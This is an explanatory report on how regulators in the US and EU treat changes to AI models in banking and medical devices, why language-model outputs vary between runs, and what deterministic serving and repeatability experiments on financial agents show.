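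In the protocol, the manufacturer commits to have three radiologists label each new scan and to keep a separate test set of 400 scans with bleeding and 800 without. The current version finds 368 of the 400 bleeds (92%) and correctly clears 720 of the 800 other scans (90%). The new version must do at least as well on both measures, and its detection rate must not fall by more than two percentage points on any type of scanner. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer notes that training on scans from new scanners could make the model worse on old ones, so the protocol requires separate results for each type.

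The FDA reviews these commitments before the retrained model exists. A year later the manufacturer retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. The new version finds 380 bleeds (95%) and clears 728 of the other scans (91%), and it passes on every type of scanner. The manufacturer records the results, updates the product's labeling, tells hospitals what has changed and releases the new version. If detection on older scanners had fallen by three points, the manufacturer could not have released the update under the plan, regardless of the overall average.

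The improved version could still get some scans wrong that the old one got right. It might find 20 bleeds that the old version missed and miss 8 that the old version found, for a net gain of 12. A hospital that reran last year's scans could therefore get different answers on some of them, and it would need to know which version processed each scan to explain the differences.

The FDA wants a plan to contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "switch to a better model when one comes out" would be too vague. The manufacturer would need a new application to make the product also detect strokes caused by blocked arteries. A plan is difficult to write for a product built on a hosted model, because the manufacturer cannot describe a change that its AI provider has not yet decided to make. The manufacturer could keep using a dated version of the model, or run an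 open-weight model itself and choose when to change it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a similar mechanism, and its requirements are law. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness and many that are part of medical devices. The list of high-risk uses does not include banks' monitoring for money laundering, so the requirements probably would not apply to an EU version of the restaurant alert.

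Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The consistency requirement applies to those three properties, so a credit model has to remain accurate, robust and secure over time, but it does not have to produce the same text or score on every run. The same article includes duties for systems that continue to learn in use, which implies that the Act does not require systems to be frozen.

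Large variation between runs could still be a problem under Article 15, which also requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system. A regulator might reasonably call a model insufficiently robust if it approved a loan application on one run and refused the same application on the next. The article sets no numerical limit on such variation.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system operates. A lender could meet this duty by keeping a complete log of a decision, even if the model that made it no longer exists.

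Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented "shall not constitute a substantial modification". As with an FDA plan, the provider can change the system more freely if it specifies the changes beforehand.

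Suppose a lender has built a credit-scoring system on a date-stamped version of a hosted language model, and the AI company retires that version. The lender could have planned for this by documenting the tests that any successor must pass. If it did not, and the new model affects accuracy or robustness, the system may need a new assessment. The provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the assessment itself, so this would mean more work but no wait for outside approval, which many medical devices need. A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties, which may discourage buyers from replacing the underlying model themselves.

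These requirements do not apply yet. They were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for credit scoring and other listed uses, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the 2026 amendments, they apply to these uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

### Credit law and how long records must last

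US credit law does not prohibit lenders from changing a model, and in one case requires it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a lender use an applicant's age in a credit-scoring system only if the system is statistically sound. The lender must revalidate the system periodically and make sure it is "adjusted as necessary to maintain predictive ability". A lender that left its scoring model unchanged as its accuracy declined would not meet this requirement.

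A lender that refuses credit must also, by law, be able to give the applicant the specific main reasons. This can be harder with a language model than with a short list of weighted factors, because the reasons the model writes may not be the real ones.

The periods for keeping records vary widely:

| Regime | What the firm must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-money-laundering rules | Filed reports of suspicious activity and supporting records | 5 years from filing |
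| US credit law (Regulation B) | Applications, information used to evaluate them, and reasons for refusal | 25 months after notice of the decision for consumers; generally 12 months for small businesses |
| US medical device rules | Quality records | The device's lifetime, and at least 2 years from its release |
| EU AI Act, logs | Automatically generated logs under the firm's control | 6 months, unless other law provides otherwise |
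| EU AI Act, technical file | The provider's technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| SR 11-7, SR 26-2 and SS1/23 | Documentation of models | No fixed period |

The eighteen-month gap in the restaurant example falls between these periods. A US lender would still have to hold the file on a refused consumer loan, but an EU company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum period could have deleted them a year earlier. The company would still have the technical file, which describes the system in general but doesn't show what happened in a particular case. Financial firms in the EU must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

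None of these periods expressly requires a lender or bank to keep a working copy of the model, so a firm that wants to be able to rerun old decisions has to arrange that itself.

### Where silence may favor the older model

Excluding generative AI from SR 26-2 could make banks either more or less likely to adopt stronger models. American Banker reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance as making room for responsible innovation, and argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had been slowing deployment. By that argument, removing the old framework should help banks adopt stronger models.

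The same article warns that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it, and that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion piece, also argues that existing risk management expectations still apply. A bank with a statistical model can present its evidence under headings that examiners have used since 2011, while a bank with a language model has to choose its own and hope the examiner agrees. A cautious compliance officer may prefer the statistical model for that reason alone, even though no rule favors it. The OCC's framework reduces this uncertainty for national banks, but it consists largely of things a bank "may" or "could" do, so a bank cannot be sure when it has done enough.

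Private contracts can also make banks more cautious. According to American Banker, insurers have been able to use standard wording since January 2026 that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and AI vendors typically cap their liability at twelve months of fees. A bank could then bear most of the cost of a language model's mistake. Neither article has data on how many banks have chosen a weaker model as a result.

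In Europe, the definition of a substantial modification leaves the provider to judge whether a change affects compliance. This encourages providers to keep the old version, which requires no such judgment. The FDA's approach creates a similar incentive when a manufacturer's plan does not cover a change it wants to make, because the device it already sells needs no new application.

The table compares these rules with the draft Annex 22, the only one that requires identical outputs.

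| Rule | Legal status | Repeatable output required? | Stable version required? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | Guidance, now withdrawn | No | No, but banks were to validate material changes and log changes to code | Independent validation, monitoring, documentation |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance; excludes generative and agentic AI | No | No | Validation, monitoring and documentation suited to the risk |
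| OCC's examiner framework | Advice to examiners; no duties for banks | No; allows for non-determinism | No; suggests reassessment after material changes | Suggested testing, monitoring and records |
| SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | No | No; allows for recalibration | Independent validation, monitoring, documentation |
| Regulation B | Binding | No | No; some scoring systems must be adjusted when they lose accuracy | Reasons for refusal and records of the application |
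| FDA device rules | Binding law, with guidance on change plans | No general requirement | Yes for significant changes, unless the FDA clears them or an authorized plan covers them | Test results and records of changes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but performance must stay consistent | No, but an unplanned substantial change needs a new assessment | Logs and technical documentation |
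| Draft Annex 22, critical uses | Draft | Yes | Yes, during use | Independent test data, explanations, monitoring |

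## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Most of the rules described so far let outputs vary, but a firm that wants to replay an old decision still has to know why they do. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when the model hasn't changed, for two reasons. The software may pick tokens at random, which a customer can turn off if the provider still offers that setting. Rounding in the arithmetic can also differ slightly between runs, and only whoever runs the computers can prevent that.

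### How temperature turns scores into choices

A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, zᵢ is its score, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the model's vocabulary.

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens for the restaurant alert, "close" with a score of 2.0 and "escalate" with a score of 1.9. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "close" is 0.525, so the software picks it slightly more than half the time. At 0.2, dividing by the temperature widens the gap between the scores from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.622. At 0.01, it is 0.99995. At zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding instead.

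Random picking can still give repeatable output. The *Deterministic Inference* manual page for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, describes how to get the same response every time at a temperature above zero by fixing the random draws with a seed. This works only if the model's scores also stay the same.

Greedy decoding depends on stable scores even more than sampling with a fixed seed does. Suppose two tokens score 2.000 and 1.999, and a rounding difference swaps the scores. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability falls from 0.50025 to 0.49975, which would rarely change a draw made with the same seed. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so it switches to the other token every time.

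### Why the scores vary on a shared server

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1242. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1234 down to 1230 at each step, so the total is 1230. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1230 and 8, then rounds their sum from 1238 to 1240.

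Real computers keep more digits than this, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

A model computes its scores through many additions, and their order depends on how busy the server is. Language models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. To keep a GPU busy, the serving software processes requests from several users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how batch size affects the order of the additions. If there is only one request, the software may split a sum between two processors so that neither sits idle, which is like adding the four numbers above in pairs. If there are four requests,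 it can give each processor whole sums to do from left to right. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

The same prompt can give different answers because a server processes it in a group with other customers' requests, which the customer can't control. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same groups would repeat its outputs. Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation is rarely caused by the computer adding parallel processors' results in the unpredictable order they arrive, though this is a common explanation. When it multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

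Outputs sometimes vary even when nobody else is using the machine. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that one routine for models with compressed weights added results in the order they arrived, so its outputs varied from run to run. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports another case, in which rerunning a model in the same process gave identical results at only 30% of positions. The deterministic setting in PyTorch, the software framework used, did not help. The paper traces the problem to one library for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. With that library switched off, all results matched and the model ran no slower.

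### The experiment with 1,000 answers

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much answers to the same prompt vary on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. At temperature zero, it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the next token they split: 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. Most of the variety came later, as the 992 answers diverged from one another.

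All 1,000 answers were identical after the lab replaced the operations that depended on batch size with batch-invariant ones. These add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch.

The difficulty is that the software must split the work the same way for every batch size. For attention, the lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a sum over 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. This can leave processors idle when the batch is small. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, standard software took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, still 62% longer than the standard software.

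### How one changed token becomes a different answer

A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the best token's lead is much larger than the error. But the chance of a visible effect grows with the length of the answer. If rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing the choice at each token, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of diverging somewhere. The chance is 1% for a 10-token answer and over 99.99% for a 10,000-token answer.

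Real flips happen mostly where two tokens are nearly tied, rather than being spread evenly as in this calculation, so some prompts almost never diverge and others diverge early. The calculation also counts only the first flip. After that, the model continues from different text, so later tokens can differ without any further rounding error.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, observed that a model's answers can change with how requests are batched. They ran 350 requests through the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 one at a time, then repeated them in varying batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, the next followed almost immediately.

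Responses with different wording can still reach the same decision. But *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the answer on 33 of 1,319 school math problems, or 2.5%. If that rate held for a bank that processes 10,000 alerts a month, about 250 decisions would depend on how busy the server was. The rate for alerts could be higher or lower, depending on how many are close calls for the model. A bank can measure it by rerunning old alerts under light and heavy load.

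### Why long reasoning makes it worse

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives small errors more chances to change the text. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with two ordinary ones. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviations across these configurations on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. The models used BF16, a common 16-bit number format.

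| Model | Reasoning model? | Variation in accuracy (percentage points) | Variation in answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 | 119 |

The gap in length is partly due to the set-up, which let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. The accuracy figures are also rough, because the test has 30 problems and one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by only 1.04 points, even though its text diverged on more than 90% of them. A stable average does little to help a bank explain one particular decision, since some answers may have become wrong while others became right.

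For the restaurant alert, a bank could have the model output only "close" or "escalate". So short an output would leave far fewer chances for a flip, although a borderline case could still get either answer. The bank would lose the written reasoning, and probably some accuracy on hard cases.

### Number formats and hardware

The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. BF16 keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two tokens with scores of 20.03 and 19.97 both round to 20 and tie. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps slightly more than three digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

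Calculating with more digits makes answers much more consistent. When Yuan and colleagues ran the same reasoning model on the 500 problems in FP32, only 2.2% of its answers diverged across the 12 configurations. But FP32 needs twice the memory and time of BF16, and it reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. The researchers also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

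An unnoticed change of number format can make a replay produce different text even if everything else stays the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models with up to 7 billion parameters in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Depending on the model and test, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats, even though the answers were at most 256 tokens long. Repeated runs within one format were identical. As Du and colleagues point out, serving software may choose the format by default, so a copy of a model set up for an audit could fail to reproduce the logged text.

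In one small model, 59 of 100 math answers diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 just before the texts split. The typical gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 in the diverging answers, compared with 5.9 in the answers that agreed. The total rounding error inside the model was about the same in both groups, so whether an answer diverged depended on how close the top two tokens were.

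This suggested a fix in which the software checks for near-ties and, when it finds one, recalculates only the final scores in FP32. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points in the models that improved most, and answers took less than 4% longer. The fix had no benefit when the batch contained eight or more requests, so it would not help much on a busy server.

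Decisions agreed more often than text did, but how much more depended on the model. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote computer programs, the text was the same in both formats for only 26.2% of tasks, but the programs either both passed or both failed in 97.6%. On math problems, the same model got 27% right in one format and 28% in the other, but it got 19% of the problems right in only one of the two formats. Llama 3.2 3B, which got 66% right, did this on only 2% of problems. Models that are good at a task may therefore make more consistent decisions, though two models are too few to establish this.

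### Deterministic serving and what it costs

The two main open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now have deterministic modes that build on the Thinking Machines work. Both modes are off by default. vLLM's mode is in beta, according to the manual page *Batch Invariance*. vLLM's developers have tested it on models ranging from under a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest open-weight models.

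LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the first version of SGLang's deterministic mode. SGLang's developers ran test prompts 50 times in different batches. One test gave 18 different outputs with the mode off, but every test gave only one with it on. The developers recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was slow.

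Measured costs vary widely with the model, the hardware and the pattern of requests:

| Test | Model and software | Cost compared with the standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, modified vLLM | 62% more time |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, SGLang | 34% more time on average with the two faster attention libraries |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | 11 simultaneous requests, SGLang's mode | Up to 56% less output per second |
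| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, vLLM | Up to 74% less output per second |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B, both programs | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |

The modes can be expensive, since a bank whose server produced 74% less output would need almost four times as many GPUs for the same work. These figures are not evidence that the modes have become slower, because the later tests used larger models and different measures.

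Using deterministic mode for only a few important requests may not avoid much of the slowdown. In the test by Gond and colleagues, a batch of 11 ordinary requests produced a total of 931 tokens a second. When one of them required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and the total fell to about 415.

An alternative is to generate tokens in the fast mode and then check them in groups with a fixed-size calculation. If a token differs from the checked version, the software returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the software does this extra work only for requests that require determinism.

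Zhao and colleagues keep the fast operations but control the batch size. Their software processes each prompt by itself, then generates answers in fixed-size batches, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits a bank that processes thousands of alerts overnight better than one that sends a request every few minutes, because most of the computation in a nearly empty batch goes to dummy tokens.

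Xin and colleagues' method adds the least overhead of those in these studies. They noticed that many fast operations are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between operations as the load changes. Their program, Detent, fixes those choices before the server starts. On four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard mode. Operators have to tune it for the expected traffic, since settings meant for a different workload can take more than four times as long.

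Developers can also design models for determinism from the start. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, the model's developers built batch-invariant operations for both training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". If other developers do the same, the speed penalty may largely disappear.

### Whether the deterministic modes work

A deterministic mode that passes tests with one model may fail with another. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared raw scores bit by bit while changing the batch, the way the software divided a long prompt, and the reuse of stored calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons, as did SGLang's with one of the two attention libraries tested. With the other library, only 3 of 384 pairs matched in a test comparing the scores SGLang calculated while reading a text with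 those it calculated while writing it.

With Gemma 3 4B, both programs had mismatches in every category. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the raw scores does not always change the text, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a software error. But a bank that needs an exact replay should at least check that its model is on the list and test its own combination of model, software and hardware.

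Tests cannot cover every possible load, so Qin and colleagues wrote a serving program and used proof-checking software to verify it. They proved that, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and seed always give the same scores and tokens, whatever else the server is doing. The proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and the software that translates the program for the GPU. So far the program runs on only one GPU at a time, and it is slower than the standard modes.

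A proof like this comes closer than any test to the guarantee that the draft Annex 22 would require, but the annex would still exclude the language model.

### What self-hosting adds

A bank that runs its own model can choose the number format, hardware, serving software and batching, so it can get deterministic output from a large model as well as a small one. It has to configure the system for this, because the output of standard vLLM and SGLang varies with server load, whether the bank or a provider runs the server.

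The simplest solution is to process one request at a time, which removes the effect of batching but wastes most of a GPU's capacity. A small bank with a few dozen alerts a day could probably work this way. A larger bank would need a deterministic mode, and it would have to use it for the original decisions, because switching it on eighteen months later does not reliably reproduce an answer the model wrote in the standard mode.

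Cankaya, who works on ways to verify what AI data centers compute, proposes keeping the fast mode and recording more. Reruns gave identical results when the GPU type, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were all fixed, except with the routine that added numbers in order of arrival. Results also matched between two GPUs of the same type at different cloud companies. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so a bank could log the batch size at each step and later rerun a request with dummy requests filling the batch. The log would need about 1,000 extra numbers for a 1,000-token answer.

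Logging batch size may not be enough to reproduce an answer if the server reuses earlier calculations to save time. In tests by Qin and colleagues, standard vLLM's outputs matched in only 3 of 14 comparisons when it reused part of a previous request. A bank would have to log that reuse as well, or turn it off.

Hardware is harder to preserve than a log. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to a single hardware type, software version, number format and GPU count. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes how splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can change its output for the same input, even under greedy decoding. If the bank replaces its GPUs before the examiner asks about the restaurant, keeping the same weights and software will not guarantee the same text.

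The bank could keep one old machine for replays, or rent the same type of GPU for as long as a cloud company offers it. Cankaya also built a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor and checked it on a full calculation through a 4-billion-parameter model. The program might one day let an auditor replay a case without the original hardware, but it would probably be very slow for a long answer from a large model.

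## Experiments on repeatability, model size and reliability

Making a large model deterministic takes special serving software and usually slows it down. Choosing a small model seems easier, but may not make the output repeatable. In a November 2025 experiment by Khatchadourian and Franco, two small models repeated their output exactly and a large one almost never did, but later experiments make it doubtful that size was the reason. The later experiments also show that a model can repeat a decision without repeating the steps behind it, and can repeat a wrong decision as exactly as a right one.

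### The case for small models

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three kinds of financial work. The models answered questions about the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages retrieved by a search step. They also wrote client summaries in a fixed format with a required disclaimer, and turned plain-English questions into SQL database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

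The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

| Model | Where it ran | Questions on filings | Summaries | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Local machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 (8 billion) | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM's cloud | 56% | 88% | 100% |
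| GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion) | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The paper concludes that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks, and it labels the 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant". It attributes that model's variation to the architecture of very large models and expresses doubt that configuration can fix it.

The gap between 16 matching runs and 2 is much too wide to be chance. The perfect scores are less certain, because a model that matched in all 16 runs could have a true match rate as low as 81%, by the paper's calculation. Results from small samples also vary a lot. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5 gave identical answers about the filings in 56% of runs when it handled one request at a time, 94% with four at once and 56% with sixteen.

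### Whether size is the cause

The five models differed in more than size. They came from five developers, and only Qwen2.5 ran locally. Granite ran in IBM's cloud and still repeated its outputs perfectly, so cloud serving does not by itself prevent exact repetition. The paper states that deterministic behavior carries over between local and cloud systems, but no model ran in both. Its evidence is that one model was consistent locally and a different one was consistent in the cloud.

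GPT-OSS-120B was also the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, which by itself makes exact repetition harder. On SQL, its outputs matched in 12.5% of runs at temperature zero and 31% at 0.2, although more randomness should make outputs less alike. With 16 runs, this may be chance. It is also consistent with the temperature setting having no effect on that model, which the study did not rule out.

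Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with Qwen3-235B is the clearest evidence against size as the cause. That model is almost twice as big as GPT-OSS-120B, yet batch-invariant software was enough to make its answers identical. A high parameter count therefore does not make variation unavoidable, whatever caused it in GPT-OSS-120B.

Comparing models from one family is a fairer test of size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shifted from run to run in four versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The shifts were about the same at every size. This result does not support the idea that small models' calculations vary less from run to run, though the test did not include models above 12 billion parameters or compare whole answers.

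Small models can be less consistent than larger ones. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeatedly asked three small and three medium-sized models the same multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model gave practically the same answer every time. At their best temperature, the small models did so on 53% to 79% of questions, and the medium-sized ones on 96% to 99%. At least part of the experiment used random sampling, so it mostly measured how strongly a model favors one answer. That also matters under greedy decoding, because answers diverge when the options are nearly tied.

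*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) states that larger models vary more than smaller ones, but it cites Khatchadourian and Franco for this, so the claim is not independent evidence.

A 7-billion-parameter model may well be cheaper for a bank to run repeatably, since it fits on one GPU. The bank still needs to test its own combination of model, server and task, and it cannot assume that a larger model would fail the same test.

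### The same decision by different steps

The 2025 experiment compared finished text. An AI agent that investigates an alert also calls tools, such as a sanctions search, and an examiner may want to know whether it would make the same checks again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared both the agents' decisions and the sequences of tools they called.

He used two invented workloads of 50 cases each. In one, the agent investigated a transaction alert using a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, then chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. In the other, it dealt with errors in financial data and chose to fix, escalate or quarantine the record. The table shows the share of cases in which every run agreed.

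| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: same decision | Alerts: same tools in the same order | Data errors: same decision | Data errors: same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, local | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, local | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hosted | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hosted (44 alerts) | 3 | 68% | 41% | Not tested | Not tested |
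| Claude Sonnet 4, hosted | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, hosted (25 data errors) | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Changing the order in which an agent calls its tools is often harmless. On the alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in every run of every case, and only the order or the number of calls varied. For the restaurant's deposits, it makes little difference whether an agent reads the customer profile before or after it searches the sanctions list.

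Other changes between runs matter more. When a trade had a negative price because of a data error, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. Comparing only the final decisions would have shown perfect agreement. Conversely, on three alerts, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

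The small Qwen model again looks best. A local Granite model, which the table omits, scored 100% on every measure for alerts, but it never called a tool, so it made those decisions without looking anything up.

Khatchadourian describes several defects that limit what these figures can show. He meant to run every model at temperature zero, but his software never sent that setting to Anthropic, which makes Claude, even though it logged the temperature as zero. The Claude models therefore ran at Anthropic's default temperature, and nobody can tell how much of their variation came from random sampling.

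The software also recorded the last option on the list ("investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data errors) whenever it could not find a valid decision in a model's output. A model that produced unreadable output eight times in a row would therefore have scored as perfectly consistent. The surviving records do not mark these substitutions. The October 2026 version of the study also omits a third workload with inconsistent labels, along with some statistical projections that earlier versions had included.

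### How the number of reruns changes the result

The local models in that study ran eight times per case and the hosted ones only three, which favors the hosted ones. Suppose a system closes an alert in 90% of runs and escalates it in 10%. The chance that k independent runs all agree is:

P = 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

The chance that all runs agree is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%, with three runs. It falls to 43% with eight runs and 19% with 16, the number in the 2025 experiment. A test with fewer runs is therefore less likely to detect that the same system gives inconsistent answers.

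The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how the hosted models might have done over eight runs. Claude Sonnet 4 was unanimous on 82% of alerts in three runs. If every alert had the same underlying split of about 94 to 6, the model would have been unanimous on only 59% of alerts in eight runs. Real alerts differ, and the drop would be smaller if most were clear-cut and a few were close calls. A bank that compares two systems should run both the same number of times.

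A bank should also choose the number of reruns based on how rare a change it wants to detect. Three reruns of each alert are enough to find borderline cases that flip often, but they will usually miss a decision that changes once in a hundred runs.

### Newer hosted models and a fixed workflow

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) repeated the comparison with two newer hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model ran three times on the same 100 cases in July 2026. This time the software recorded what the agent sent to each tool and what the tool returned, and it marked unreadable answers as failures.

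Each case's score was the share of runs that gave the most common result. The two models scored 95% and 94% on decisions, but 52% and 45% on the full sequence of tools, inputs and results.

With three runs, a case scores 67% if one run differs from the other two, so an average of 95% means that the runs reached different decisions in roughly one case in seven. The lowest possible score is 33%, when all three results differ, so 45% on the full sequence is close to the minimum. Even where all three decisions agreed, the steps differed in about two-thirds of cases.

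Some of that variation is only wording. When an agent alerts a person, it writes a reason, and a rephrased reason counts as a different step. But in one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes using terms that varied slightly across three runs. In two runs it found an entry on 50 similar cases, all of which had ended in escalation, and in the third it found nothing. The agent escalated every time, but an examiner who asked for the basis of the decision would get a different answer depending on the run.

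Two small local models were far more consistent on another task. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 each processed 50 account reconciliations eight times. In 99 of the 100 combinations of model and case, the decision, the final text and every tool call were identical across all eight runs. Khatchadourian excluded the remaining combination because Qwen 3.5 made formatting errors.

The small and hosted models were tested under different conditions. Every reconciliation required the same four tool calls, while the hosted models chose their own, and the requests to the hosted models left temperature at its default. The small models' advantage could therefore come from their size, local serving, the sampling settings or the fixed workflow. The unequal run counts don't explain it. When Khatchadourian cut the local models' runs from eight to three in his older data, their decisions and tool sequences still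 agreed at almost the same rate.

A useful next experiment would run the same model both locally and on a provider's shared servers, with the same workflow and settings, which none of the three studies did. Until someone runs it, a fixed workflow deserves as much of a bank's attention as model size, because the bank can impose one on a model of any size.

### Records that agree because they share a gap

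A replay is useful only if the records are complete. To test this, Khatchadourian ran Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 (about 3 billion parameters) three times each on eight invented bookkeeping cases. All the repeats matched exactly. He then made two altered copies of the 48 records, one without the first tool call and one without any tool calls.

Agreement stayed perfect in both copies, because every damaged record matched other records with the same damage. A check for compulsory tools found the gaps in only half of the records, because the agent did not have to use a tool in the others. Comparison with a second log, which the software wrote as each tool finished, revealed every gap.

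A bank could get a similar second log from the systems the agent calls. If the agent's record contains no sanctions search for the restaurant owner, the bank could check the sanctions system's own log to see whether the search happened. Logs from separate systems would be stronger evidence than the experiment's two logs, because those came from the same program and a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

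In the same experiment, Granite 4.1 repeated an error in all three runs. The rules required escalation for any difference of 1,000 cents or more, but the model found a difference of 2,000 cents and chose "investigate" each time. Its steps were also identical across the runs.

### A gatekeeper that repeats its mistakes

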